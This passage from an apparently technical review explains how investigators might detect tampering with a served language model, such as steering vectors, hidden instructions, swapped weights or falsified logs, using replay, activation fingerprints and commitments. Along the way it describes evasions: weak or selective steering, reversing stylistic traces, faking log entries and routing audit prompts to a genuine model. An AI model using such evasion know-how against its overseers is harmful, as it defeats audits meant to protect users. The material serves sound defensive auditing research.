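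The theorems also concern exact equality between numbers of unlimited precision, but computers round. Operators often round more coarsely than they need to in order to save memory, which is known as quantisation. Mishra and colleagues state that their theory doesn't cover its effects, so for a heavily quantised model the claim that no prompt matches rests on tests rather than proof. It matters which numbers the operator rounds. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding the weights of several models to 4 bits. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, rounded the activations of Llama 3 and Qwen models instead, and found no collisions at 8 bits and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

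### Trying to recover a prompt from steered activations

Mishra and colleagues tested their result by running SipIt on steered activations. They used three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with about a billion weights or fewer. For each model, they tried ten prompts with each of two steering vectors, one that suppressed refusals and one that gave the model an "evil" persona. SipIt recovered the prompts from natural activations, but with steered ones it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because no token in the vocabulary produced an activation close to the recorded one.

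They then made the program accept the nearest token at each position, however poor the match. In most cases this recovered the original prompt, and in the rest it came close. When one prompt asked for advice on getting ahead quickly in a career, the steered model recommended sabotaging people who stood in the way, but the nearest match to its activations was still the original question, word for word. When the group ran the recovered prompts without steering, the model always gave its ordinary replies. Raising the steering strength didn't move the activations towards a different prompt.

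This was a small experiment, and SipIt considers only prompts of the same length as the original. Its failure to find a matching prompt is therefore weak evidence that none exists, and the main support for that claim has to come from the theorems. The nearest-match result may be more useful to an investigator. If someone had steered the budgeting firm's model and the firm had saved the activations, a program that looked for the closest prompt would probably have returned the customer's innocent question. To notice anything wrong, the investigator would have had to check how far the saved activations were from those the question normally produces.

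### Unreachable activations, reachable text

Very different activations can lead to the same text, so a prompt may be able to produce the same reply as a steered model. Mishra and colleagues seem to suggest otherwise when they write in a figure caption that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt", but their theorems are about activations.

One reason is that sampling discards most of the information in an activation. One activation in Gemma 3 27B takes up about 86,000 bits, while choosing one token out of 262,000 conveys about 18. A vast number of activations must therefore lead to the same token, and the log records only the token.

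Mishra and colleagues got the same reply with and without steering. They put a steered model's reply into a prompt and told an unsteered Llama model to copy it. It did so word for word, but its activations at those words still didn't match the steered ones. The two runs had different prompts, so someone with complete logs could have told them apart, but someone who saw only the replies could not.

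Even with the original prompt, an unsteered model gives almost any reply some probability. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the standard formula for turning a model's final scores into probabilities never gives a token exactly zero. The unsteered budgeting model could therefore have recommended the fraudulent scheme and written out its address by chance. That chance may be far too small to take seriously, and an investigator can estimate it by re-running the logged request.

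Sampling rules create an exception. Many serving systems discard unlikely tokens before the draw, for instance by keeping only the 50 most likely. If the first token of the scheme's address ranked 400th at that point, the unsteered model could not have chosen it, and the investigator could rule out an unlucky draw. This argument requires the sampling settings and the complete text that the model received, and the budgeting firm's log has neither. Discarded tokens also fail Camargo's condition, so an adjustment could produce the address only if it was made before the cut and lifted that first token into the top 50.

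### Steering that imitates an instruction

Mishra and colleagues leave open how closely steered activations can match those a prompt produces. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) partly answer this in *Steer Like the LLM*, where they trained steering to imitate written instructions. They first measured an instruction's effect at each token by subtracting the model's activations without the instruction from its activations with it. The effect was strong at some tokens and barely present at others, so ordinary steering, which is equally strong at every token, imitates it poorly. Their version computes a separate strength for each token from that token's activations, and it learns both the strengths and the steering vectors from cases where an instruction succeeded.

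They scored each method by its relative error,

$$\frac{\|\Delta_{\text{instruction}} - \Delta_{\text{steering}}\|}{\|\Delta_{\text{instruction}}\|}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change in activations that the method causes. A perfect imitation scores 0, and doing nothing scores 1. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, tested on flattery, ordinary steering at one layer scored above 1 at that layer, so it was a worse match than no steering at all, and dropped below 1 further on. The trained version, applied at all layers, did much better. From layer 10 onwards its activations were closer to those produced by the instruction than the activations produced by a reworded instruction with the same meaning.

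This is compatible with the theorems, which concern exact matches, but it weakens any test that relies on near matches. An investigator would have to allow some tolerance for rounding, and if that tolerance were wide enough to treat two wordings of one instruction as equivalent, this kind of steering would also pass. Even saved activations might then fail to distinguish a hidden instruction from steering trained to imitate it closely.

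The replies also overlapped. At the same level of coherence, the trained steering brought out the target personality slightly more than the instruction did in two Llama models (92.5 against 91.5 and 96.4 against 95.7 out of 100), and by a wider margin in a Qwen model (83.9 against 71.6). Trained steering was less reliable for instructions about format, such as how many sections to write, and it needs more preparation than ordinary steering, which subtracts one average from another. An intruder in a hurry would probably use the ordinary kind, which is easier to distinguish from an instruction if somebody has kept the activations.

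### Detecting a change and locating it

Camargo distinguishes detecting a shift in a system's behaviour from attributing it to a component. Detection can be fairly easy. In the two-token example, an investigator with a trusted copy of the original model would expect it to write "guaranteed" about 30 times in 100 attempts. If the firm's assistant writes it 60 times, chance is not a plausible explanation, because the original model would do that in fewer than one in a million sets of 100 attempts. But fine-tuning, a hidden instruction, steering or a probability rule could each have caused the increase, and another 10,000 attempts would only measure it more precisely.

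Tests of commercial services run into this problem. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe an audit called IRIS, which prompts a service for random digits, coin flips and similar strings. Models are bad at randomness, and each is biased in its own way, so the answers work as a fingerprint. Among 15 pairs of providers offering the same model, IRIS flagged 14 as different. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to quantisation and to differences in the low-level code that does the arithmetic. *KBF* (2026), which presents a competing audit, adds that Bruckner found that ten of 34 such pairs differed more than different models do. It concludes that a fingerprint of this kind measures "the serving configuration together with the weights".

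If IRIS flagged the budgeting assistant, the cause could be a steering vector or just a cloud machine that rounds numbers differently. It could also miss steering that an intruder had limited to questions about savings. But Zhang and colleagues designed IRIS to catch providers that substitute a cheaper model, and it can identify the substitute if that model is in its library.

Steering tends to leave traces in writing style. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared steered and unsteered replies from three models on 15 features, such as formality and use of evidence. They found a statistically significant shift in 424 of 495 tests (86%), and the steered text was generally more ambiguous and contradictory. These are tendencies across many pairs of replies, so they are weak evidence about any single reply. A hidden instruction to write casually could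 also shift formality. A second vector, aimed at the affected feature, reversed about 78% of the shifts the researchers tried to undo, so a careful intruder could remove much of the evidence.

A signal from inside the model would come closer to locating the cause. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when someone was steering them. The best one detected steering 95.5% of the time on concepts left out of its training, with no false alarms on unsteered controls. The budgeting firm would have needed to be using such a model before the fraud and to have kept its reports. The training also made the models easier to steer.

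Telling the possible causes apart generally requires information from outside the conversation. Camargo's examples include access to the system's internals, runs of a reference model, and signed evidence of what was loaded. In the savings case, the records needed would depend on which explanations are being compared.

| Information from the time of the reply | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
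| Full text that the model received | Whether an instruction or a retrieved document mentioned the scheme |
| Hash of the weight file in use | Whether the weights were the developer's published ones |
| Vectors and probability rules in use | Whether the serving software changed the activations or the output probabilities |
| Sampling settings | Whether the unaltered model could have chosen the logged tokens |
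| Saved activations | Whether they fit the full text and the published weights |

None of these is enough alone. Even if the hash matches, someone could still have steered the model. A mismatch doesn't prove sabotage, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. Von Strauss points out, for example, that reordering a model's neurons, with matching changes to their connections, leaves its behaviour exactly as it was. Saved activations can also miss tampering. A rule that adjusts output probabilities acts after the last layer, so the activations for the logged text would match the published model's even if the rule had chosen every word.

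Together, the records can narrow the list of possible causes considerably. Suppose the full input never mentions the scheme, the hash matches, and the saved activations differ from the published model's on the same text by far more than rounding would explain. Steering is then the leading explanation. If the activations match instead, an unlucky draw, a probability rule and a falsified reply all remain possible, and the investigator would next check the sampling settings and the record of active rules.

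## Re-running a logged request to test whether the log is complete

Re-running means feeding a logged request and reply through a trusted copy of the model to check how probable the reply is. If the budgeting firm's log contains everything that shaped the reply, the trusted copy should assign the logged words about the same probability as the firm's own model did. If the probability is much lower, something is missing from the log or differs from what the firm declared. The cause could be a hidden instruction, a retrieved page, altered weights, a steering vector or a rewritten log entry.

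### The procedure

1. Get the weights that the firm says it used, along with its settings. In the savings case the weights are public.
2. Assemble the full text the model received and put the logged reply at the end.
3. Run the trusted model once over all of it and save the scores it gives to the possible next tokens at each position in the reply.
4. Measure how far each logged token is from what the trusted model would have chosen, and combine the results into one number.
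5. Compute the same number for runs known to be honest, and flag the logged reply if it falls outside their range.

The trusted model processes the logged reply instead of writing a new one, so both runs stay on the same text. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes a similar audit, points out that one different token can change the rest of a reply, leaving little to compare. Using the logged reply also saves computing time, because the model can process existing text in parallel, often three to five times faster than it can write, according to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) in *DiFR*.

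### Why honest runs differ

The comparison with honest runs is necessary because the same model can give different replies to the same request even when the server always picks the most probable token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with this setting and got 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in naming Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

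The underlying cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a common 16-bit format. Adding the first two and then the 1 gives 1. Adding the last two first gives −65,503, which the format rounds to −65,504, and adding 65,504 to that gives 0.

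Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into pieces, and how they split them often depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server handles together. The same request can therefore get a different answer on a busy server than on a quiet one. Results can also vary with the hardware. Badash and colleagues ran one short calculation on two types of Nvidia GPU and got 0 on one and 0.0020 on the other. Differences this small rarely change a word unless two tokens are almost equally likely, but after one word changes, the rest of the reply can change too.

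Operators can remove the batch effect, but doing so slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that batch size made no difference, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. A test workload that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown of about 34%.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, records the conditions that determine the rounding and leaves the server unchanged. With the same type of GPU, weights, software, batch size and division of work between GPUs, repeated runs usually matched bit for bit. The number of other requests in the batch could affect the result, but their wording never did, so an investigator would not need to read other customers' messages. The investigator would not need that type of GPU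 either, because Badash and colleagues reproduced the GPUs' matrix multiplication exactly on an ordinary processor, and Cankaya did the same for whole blocks of a small Qwen model.

Exact replay does not yet work everywhere. Cankaya found that some routines for compressed models add numbers in whatever order the parallel calculations finish, which varies from run to run. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that only 16 of 20 repeated GPU runs matched the original token for token, and that the routine responsible had not yet been found.

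### Recreating the random draw

Most chatbots sample their output at random, but the random numbers come from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If the firm logged the seed, an investigator can recreate the same random numbers. Karvonen and colleagues based a test called Token-DiFR on this idea.

Serving programs such as vLLM draw one random number for every token in the vocabulary, add it to the model's score for that token, and pick the token with the highest total:

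$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$ before conversion to a probability, $g_i$ is the random number, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token is chosen with exactly its intended probability.

The investigator uses the logged seed to generate the same random numbers and adds them to the trusted model's scores. If $\hat t$ is the token with the highest total in the re-run and $t^*$ is the token in the log, the gap between them is

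$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*}$$

The gap is zero when the two tokens are the same. Rounding can produce a small gap when two tokens were nearly tied. A large gap means the firm's system used noticeably different scores, random numbers or settings.

In the earlier two-token example, the unaltered model gave "savings" a probability of 0.7 and "guaranteed" 0.3. Their natural logarithms, −0.357 and −1.204, can serve as the scores. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed produces 0.2 for "savings" and 0.5 for "guaranteed". Adding these to the scores gives totals of −0.157 and −0.704, so the unaltered model picks "savings". If the log contains "guaranteed", the gap between the highest total and the logged token's total is 0.547. With the same seed, the altered system's probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 give totals of −0.716 and −0.011, so it would have picked "guaranteed", as logged.

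In this example, the two systems pick the same word for 70% of seeds, and a token on which they agree has a gap of zero.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore average the gaps over many tokens. They cap very large gaps, including those for tokens that the trusted model's sampling settings would have excluded. To set the threshold, they run the declared set-up on trusted machines and measure how large the average gets from rounding alone.

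They tried this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. By their summary, more than 98% of tokens matched between honest runs and the re-run, although the figure dropped to 95% for the largest model when the honest run used different serving software. When they quantised each model's weights from 16 bits to 4, 92% to 93% of tokens still matched. Even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% matched, because at most positions one token is so probable that the random numbers hardly affect which token is chosen.

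For the largest model, batches of 300 tokens were enough to detect the compression. A batch from the compressed model scored worse than an honest one 99.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At thresholds with at most 1% false alarms, the equivalent score was 97.7%. Smaller changes were harder to detect. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 gave a score of only 77% with 10,000 tokens, though other ways of combining the gaps may do better. The researchers also drew each batch at random from many replies, so the 300-token result does not mean one 300-token reply would be enough.

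The seed is especially useful for investigating a single reply, because it lets the investigator see what the unaltered system would have written. If the gap is zero at every token, the trusted model would have written the same reply from the same input. The investigator would then not need steering to explain the fraudulent recommendation, and would look for the scheme in the hidden instruction, the retrieved pages and the model's training. Someone might still have been steering the model, but not in a way that changed this reply.

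A perfect match does not prove that the conversation took place. After the fraud, someone at the firm could run the unaltered model on the customer's question and log the harmless reply with its real seed. The false entry would pass the re-run test, and only a copy saved elsewhere, such as the customer's screenshot, would contradict it.

### Would it detect steering?

Karvonen and colleagues tested compressed weights, compressed intermediate results, wrong seeds, changed sampling settings and simulated faults in the sampler, but not steering. *TensorCommitments* (2026) includes tampering with activations among the attacks it considers, but its method checks values from inside the model, which an ordinary log does not record.

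Re-running would probably detect strong steering. Suppose the unaltered model gives the first token of the scheme's name a probability of one in a thousand, and a steering vector raises it to one in two. If nothing else changes, the token's score relative to the alternatives rises by about 6.9. When the steered model picks that token, the re-run will typically show a gap of nearly 6. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, about one token in 10,000 had a gap above 1.9, not counting tokens that the sampling settings excluded.

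Even in the same honest runs, about four in 10,000 tokens fell outside the trusted model's limits, probably because rounding had moved them across the boundary. At that rate, roughly one in nine honest 300-token replies would contain such a token. An investigator should therefore check how far outside the limit a token fell, since one that ranked 51st when the limit was 50 is probably harmless.

Weak or selective steering would be harder to detect. A vector that makes the assistant slightly more likely to favor high returns might change only a few words, all to plausible alternatives. The closest published test simulated a fault in which the sampler ignored the model's scores at 1% of positions and chose at random between the two most likely tokens. Averaging the gaps failed to detect this fault in the largest model. Karvonen and colleagues then used only the largest gaps, about one in 10,000,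 and could separate faulty from fault-free batches perfectly, but they needed 10,000 tokens, and the customer's reply might contain 200.

In the savings case, the complaint identifies the words that matter, which gives the investigator an advantage over a general audit. The investigator can examine the gaps at the scheme's name and web address alone, rather than averaging them with the gaps across ordinary advice about savings accounts. Someone still needs to measure how well this works by steering a model at several strengths and re-running its replies without the vector.

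### When the firm did not keep the seed

Without the seed, an investigator can still calculate the probability $p$ that the trusted model assigns to each logged token. The usual measure is the average of $-\ln p$ over the reply, which is higher when the tokens are less probable. Karvonen and colleagues found that detecting changes such as compression took about five to ten times as many tokens with this measure as with Token-DiFR. Honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.50 and runs compressed to 4-bit weights averaged 0.56, but individual tokens varied by about 0.9. Over 300 tokens, chance alone would move the average by about 0.05, nearly as much as the compression did.

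The average is also easy to manipulate. The researchers lowered the temperature of the compressed model until its average matched the honest model's, and the likelihood test then did little better than guessing. Token-DiFR still detected the compression. The average also depends on the subject of the text, since a list of consecutive numbers is far more predictable than a list of random ones, so an investigator should compare the savings reply with honest replies to similar questions.

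For a single reply, the probability that the unaltered model would name the scheme anywhere in it is more informative than the probability of the whole text. Any long reply is improbable as a whole. At an average surprisal of 0.5 nats per token, a particular 200-token reply has a probability of about $e^{-100}$, so a tiny value is not evidence of alteration. The investigator should consider the probability of naming the scheme together with the number of conversations. If the unaltered model would name it once in 10,000 savings conversations and the firm has handled 10,000, one such reply is about what chance would produce. If the model would name it only once in a billion, chance is a poor explanation.

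The rank test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares one reply from a service with fresh replies, typically 100, from a trusted model. It uses the trusted model's probabilities to rank the service's reply among them. If the two systems are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread over many prompts. One logged reply gives only one rank, and an unaltered system would rank last of 101 about 1% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues write that the test could not reliably detect 8-bit compression.

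Model equality tests, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced, collect many replies from two systems and check whether replies from different systems are as similar as replies from the same system. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tried this on models with compressed weights. For the smaller models, the test detected the compression less than 20% of the time and usually about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. Detection is even harder when some of the replies come from the genuine model.

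A more basic problem is that these tests need fresh replies, which would look normal if an intruder had already removed the vector. Cai and colleagues also describe how an operator could recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Re-running a logged request avoids both problems, provided nobody has altered the log, because the logged reply dates from the time of the fraud.

### When the weights are secret

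Only the developer of a closed model, or someone it trusts with the weights, can re-run a logged request on those weights. Outsiders can instead watch the service for changes. Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a service the single letter "x" at regular intervals and ask for one token in return. They average each candidate token's log probability over several requests and compare the averages from two dates. To test whether the difference is larger than expected by chance, they repeatedly shuffle the measurements between the dates and recalculate the difference.

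In tests on altered open models, this method often detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found likely changes at several of them, but did not try to identify the causes.

Only 23% of the services accessible through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely next token, so even a slight change in the model can alter how often each one appears.

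If somebody had been monitoring the budgeting assistant, a change in its answer to "x" shortly before the customer's conversation and a reversal soon after would be a strong lead, giving investigators two dates to compare with the firm's staff and access records. But that prompt would not reveal steering limited to savings questions, and if monitoring began after the fraud, there would be no earlier answers to compare.

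Another test is to ask the closed model the same question again and compare the meanings of the answers. Alimoğlu (2026) tried this in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* on questions answered by a Claude model, using a second model to measure the distance in meaning. A fixed threshold accepted 44 of 45 honest repeats and rejected 104 of 105 answers taken from other questions. But it also accepted 27 of 29 answers fabricated for the same question, even with five re-runs each. More re-runs made the distance measurement more precise, but the fabricated answers were close in meaning to the honest ones. A threshold tailored to each case caught 19 of the 29. The savings reply looks like a difficult case for this method, since most of it was ordinary advice.

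### One altered session among thousands

These tests are generally better at finding a systematic change than a single altered session. Suppose the firm re-runs 10,000 logged sessions, five of which an intruder altered, and the test detects 95% of altered sessions and wrongly flags 1% of unaltered ones. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for steering.

| | Sessions | Flagged |
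|---|---|---|
| Altered | 5 | 4.75 |
| Honest | 9,995 | 99.95 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 105 |

Fewer than five of the 105 flags would be correct, so a flagged session would have less than a 5% chance of being altered. The firm could not detect the intruder from the total either, because it would expect 100 flags, give or take about ten, even with no intruder. If the intruder had altered every session, there would be about 9,500 flags.

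The probability that a flagged session was altered depends partly on why the investigator tested it. With these rates, a flag multiplies the odds of alteration by 95. If other evidence, such as an unexplained login to the firm's server that morning, had already made alteration as likely as not, a flag would raise its probability to 99%. Repeating the test on the same session would add very little evidence, because a missing instruction or a difference in hardware would produce the same false alarm each time.

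Checking a random sample also works best against widespread tampering. Cankaya gives the chance of finding at least one false record as

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

where $p$ is the share of records that are false and $k$ is the number checked. An auditor who checks 100 sessions is almost certain to find tampering that affects a tenth of them. With five altered sessions in 10,000, the chance is about 5%, even if the test never makes a mistake.

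Exact replay would help most with single incidents. If the investigator can reproduce every rounding step and the random draw, an accurate, complete log should match at every token, so one mismatch would show that the log is wrong or incomplete. Karvonen and colleagues also propose saving compressed activations. These can reveal changes with far fewer tokens, but the firm has to store them when the request first runs.

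### What the log would have to include

| Field | Why a re-run needs it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the exact weights in use | Fine-tuned or compressed weights give different scores |
| Numerical precision | Coarser rounding can look like tampering |
| Sampling settings | They determine which tokens the system could choose |
| Seed and sampling program | They recreate the random draw |
| Full text the model received | Hidden instructions and retrieved passages change every score after them |
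| GPU type, software versions, division of work between GPUs, batch size | They make an exact match possible |

Leaving the full text out of the log is more likely to cause a false accusation than leaving out any other field. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues audited five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, with sampling turned off so that they needed no seeds. Three differed more from the reference model than the researchers' own compressed versions with 8-bit weights did. Two of those three used an older conversation template with an older hidden instruction, which probably explained much of the difference. Alimoğlu had similar trouble when the software added settings from the machine it was running on. Two honest answers to one question differed by 0.95, well above the 0.61 that the later test allowed.

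Some serving systems need further fields in the log. To save time, an operator may have a small model draft several tokens for the main model to accept or reject. The log would then have to show which tokens the main model accepted and which it replaced. Karvonen and colleagues have only outlined how to re-run such a system. A firm that openly steers its model, perhaps for a friendlier tone, would have to log the steering vector and its strength, or legitimate replies could fail the test.

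Most of these fields take up little space. Cankaya's batch size is one whole number per step, and the seed is one number per request. The seed is also hard to fake afterwards. To pass off an altered 200-token reply as the unaltered model's, an insider would need a seed that makes the unaltered model produce exactly those words. The chance that any given seed does so is near $e^{-100}$, so the insider could not realistically find one. The insider could much more easily supply a false temperature or an invented hidden instruction.

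The budgeting firm's log has none of these fields. An investigator could still use the published weights, ask the firm for its hidden instruction and calculate how likely the model was to recommend the scheme. If the assistant had retrieved a web page that has since changed or disappeared, the re-run would lack part of the input, and a reply from the unaltered model could look as if an intruder had caused it.

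## Recording activations and proving what was computed

Re-running the model lets an investigator compare only the words of a reply, most of which would be the same with or without steering. Activations hold much more information, but serving software normally discards them. If the budgeting firm had kept a record of them, an investigator could check whether the computation behind the fraudulent recommendation matched the published model's computation on the same text. Researchers have proposed records ranging from summaries of a few bytes per token to mathematical proofs that take minutes to produce.

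### How much there is to store

In Llama 3.1 8B, an activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, one layer produces 8,192 bytes per token, or 262 KB for every 32 tokens. A firm can save most of that space by instead storing an activation fingerprint, a short summary that an investigator can compare with a re-run. TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR are two methods for making these fingerprints.

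| Record | For 32 tokens | For a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at all 32 layers | 8.4 MB | 262 TB |
| Activations at the final layer | 262 KB | 8.2 TB |
| TOPLOC fingerprint | 258 bytes | 8.1 GB |
| Activation-DiFR, eight one-byte numbers per token | 256 bytes | 8 GB |

A service that handles a billion tokens a day would therefore need about 8 GB of storage a day for fingerprints, or 3 TB a year. The customer's 200-token reply would take seven TOPLOC fingerprints, plus one for the prompt, about 2 KB in total. Full activations also create a privacy problem. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that the prompt can be identified from them, so the firm would have to guard them as carefully as the conversations.

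### Two kinds of fingerprint

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records only the largest values in the final layer, because they come out nearly the same on different hardware, while rounding can erase small ones. For a block of 32 tokens, it records the 128 largest of 131,072 values.

Storing the position of each value would take more space than storing the value, so TOPLOC encodes both in a polynomial. Suppose the firm had only two values to record, 5 at position 1 and 9 at position 3. The line $y = 2x + 3$ passes through both points, so the firm stores only the 2 and the 3. The investigator re-runs the text, finds the largest values at positions 1 and 3, and puts those positions into the formula to recover 5 and 9. If the re-run's largest values were instead at positions 1 and 4, the formula would give 11 for position 4, which would match the re-run's value there only by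 coincidence. With 128 points, the formula has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. TOPLOC does this arithmetic with whole numbers and remainders, which avoids further rounding.

The comparison has to tolerate some differences. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. TOPLOC rejects a fingerprint if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average. When Ong and colleagues compared honest runs on different GPUs and software versions, at least 100 exponents always matched.

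They then tested TOPLOC on altered systems, including three with a hidden instruction. One instruction told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement whenever a user asked about health, much as in the savings case. TOPLOC rejected every altered run and accepted every unaltered one.

Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC fails to detect small changes such as quantisation when it uses one fixed threshold for all models. The threshold seems to be the problem, because a separate classifier they trained on TOPLOC's measurements detected 4-bit compression within a few tokens. Ong and colleagues had also found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit runs.

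Activation-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues designed, mixes all the values instead of selecting the largest. The firm and the investigator use a shared seed to generate the same grid of random numbers $P$, with $k$ rows and one column for each of the $D$ values in an activation. If $a$ is the activation from the original run and $\hat a$ the one from the re-run, they compute

$$f = Pa, \qquad \hat f = P\hat a, \qquad d = \|f - \hat f\|$$

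The rows of $P$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so on average

$$d^2 = \frac{k}{D}\,\|a - \hat a\|^2$$

With 32 rows and 4,096 values, squared distances shrink by a factor of about 128. Differences due to rounding and tampering shrink alike, so their relative sizes stay about the same. Using fewer rows saves space but makes the estimate noisier.

With the largest model they tested, Karvonen and colleagues needed 300 tokens to detect 4-bit compression using only the words and the seed. With fingerprints they needed two, or four under a strict limit on false alarms. Detecting a milder form of compression with fingerprints under the same limit took about 16. A test that needs so few tokens could work on the customer's reply alone, without thousands of other conversations.

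### Would a fingerprint expose steering?

In principle it should. Suppose someone steered the model at the layer where the firm takes the fingerprint. The re-run has the same text but no steering vector, so the two fingerprints differ by

$$f - \hat f = P(\lambda v + \varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the rounding error. If the steering happened at an earlier layer, $\lambda v$ gives way to whatever change reached the final one. Some change must have reached it if the steering affected the reply, because the model computes its output probabilities from the final layer's activations. The evidence also builds up at tokens where both versions of the model would have chosen the same word.

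Neither group tried a steering vector, so whether the difference would exceed the tolerance has not been tested. Ong and colleagues changed the model, the prompt and the numerical precision, while Karvonen and colleagues tested Activation-DiFR on compressed models. TOPLOC allows 90 mismatched exponents, but its worst honest run had 28, which suggests that weak steering might pass. An investigator could set a tighter limit for a particular model and machine.

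The nearest published test is in *TensorCommitments*, whose researchers added random noise to a model's layers and compared their new method with TOPLOC. The new method's median detection rate was 12% higher. TOPLOC detected nearly every case of a hidden instruction taken from TOPLOC's own tests, but the new method led by 48% when the researchers swapped names and adjectives in the prompt. They argue that a disturbance in the early layers can leave the largest values in the final layer almost intact. But random noise isn't aimed at any concept, so its effect on the final layer may differ from a steering vector's. The results also need to be repeated independently. The comparison table gives a detection rate of 0% for sharing the complete final-layer activations, but the text describes that method as a high-accuracy upper bound.

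A hidden instruction missing from the log could also cause a mismatch, as it could in a re-run of the words. A match would not rule out a change to the output probabilities, although Camargo notes that timing measurements or access to log probabilities might reveal it.

Karvonen and colleagues raise a more basic objection to all fingerprints of this kind, including their own. A match shows that the text and the activations are consistent, so the model could have processed the text, but it doesn't show that the model generated it. They call this proof of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity", and recommend a second check that uses the sampling seed. Ong and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in TOPLOC, which can't detect whether a cheaper model generated the text and the declared model only processed it.

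The firm's own server makes the fingerprint, so an investigator has to trust that the firm ran the fingerprinting code on the computation that served the customer, and that nobody made a new fingerprint after the complaint.

### Fixing the record while the model is running

A commitment lets outsiders detect whether the firm later replaced a record. When the model replies, the firm publishes a short value or gives it to an outsider, and any record it produces later has to match that value. The simplest commitment is a hash of the fingerprint, which an outsider can hold and check against without having seen the customer's data.

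Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, commits to features instead of raw activation values. The features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second neural network that rewrites an activation as a long list of feature values, most of them zero. Goodfire's steering service offered similar features. Liu's scheme has four steps.

1. At one published layer, the operator records the 32 strongest features for each token.
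2. The operator hashes each token's record, then hashes the hashes together in groups until a single value, the root, remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree.
3. The operator sends the root with the reply.
4. The verifier then picks tokens at random. The operator reveals their records with enough of the other hashes to recompute the root, and the verifier scores the features against a public library of 96 reference examples.

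The operator commits to the root before the verifier chooses which tokens to check, so it can't prepare good records for only those tokens. Liu tried 17 substitutes, including other models and models trained to imitate the right one, and the scheme rejected all of them. The best imitation scored 2.78 times the rejection threshold. Making the commitment added 18.5% to the computing time when the server handled one request at a time, and at most 2.1% when it handled 32 together.

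These tests used models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights, and none of them involved steering. The scoring is designed to detect a different model, and a steered copy of the right model might resemble the original closely enough to pass. An investigator with the published weights could do better by re-running the text and comparing the features. If a feature associated with sales language were unusually strong, for example, it might give a clue to the subject of the steering. But a record from a middle layer can't show changes made in later layers, so the firm would also need a record from the final layer. Liu set the threshold at the highest score among 112 honest samples, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 2.6%.

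The root fixes the record's contents but does not prove that the record came from the computation that served the customer. Liu suggests adding hardware attestation to prove this.

*TensorCommitments* aims to let a customer check a run without a GPU and without re-running the model. The operator turns the activations into a polynomial $f$ and publishes a commitment to it. Later the verifier asks for the polynomial's value at a point $\omega$. In the one-variable case, the value is $y$ exactly when some polynomial $q$ satisfies

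$$f(X) - y = q(X)\,(X - \omega)$$

The operator supplies a commitment to $q$, and the verifier checks the equation without seeing $f$. For a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, this added about 1% to the operator's computing time, and verification took 0.12% of the time of the original run.

The scheme uses several variables, and the paper's printed check for that case contains an error. The right-hand side should be a sum with one term for each variable, but the paper multiplies the factors together. This fails even for $f = X_1 + X_2$ at the point (0, 0), since $X_1 + X_2$ isn't a multiple of $X_1 X_2$. The paper's own division steps lead to the correct sum, so the error looks repairable. More importantly, the equation shows only that the revealed value is the one the operator committed to. To learn whether the published model would have produced that value, the investigator needs something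 to compare it with, such as the result of a re-run.

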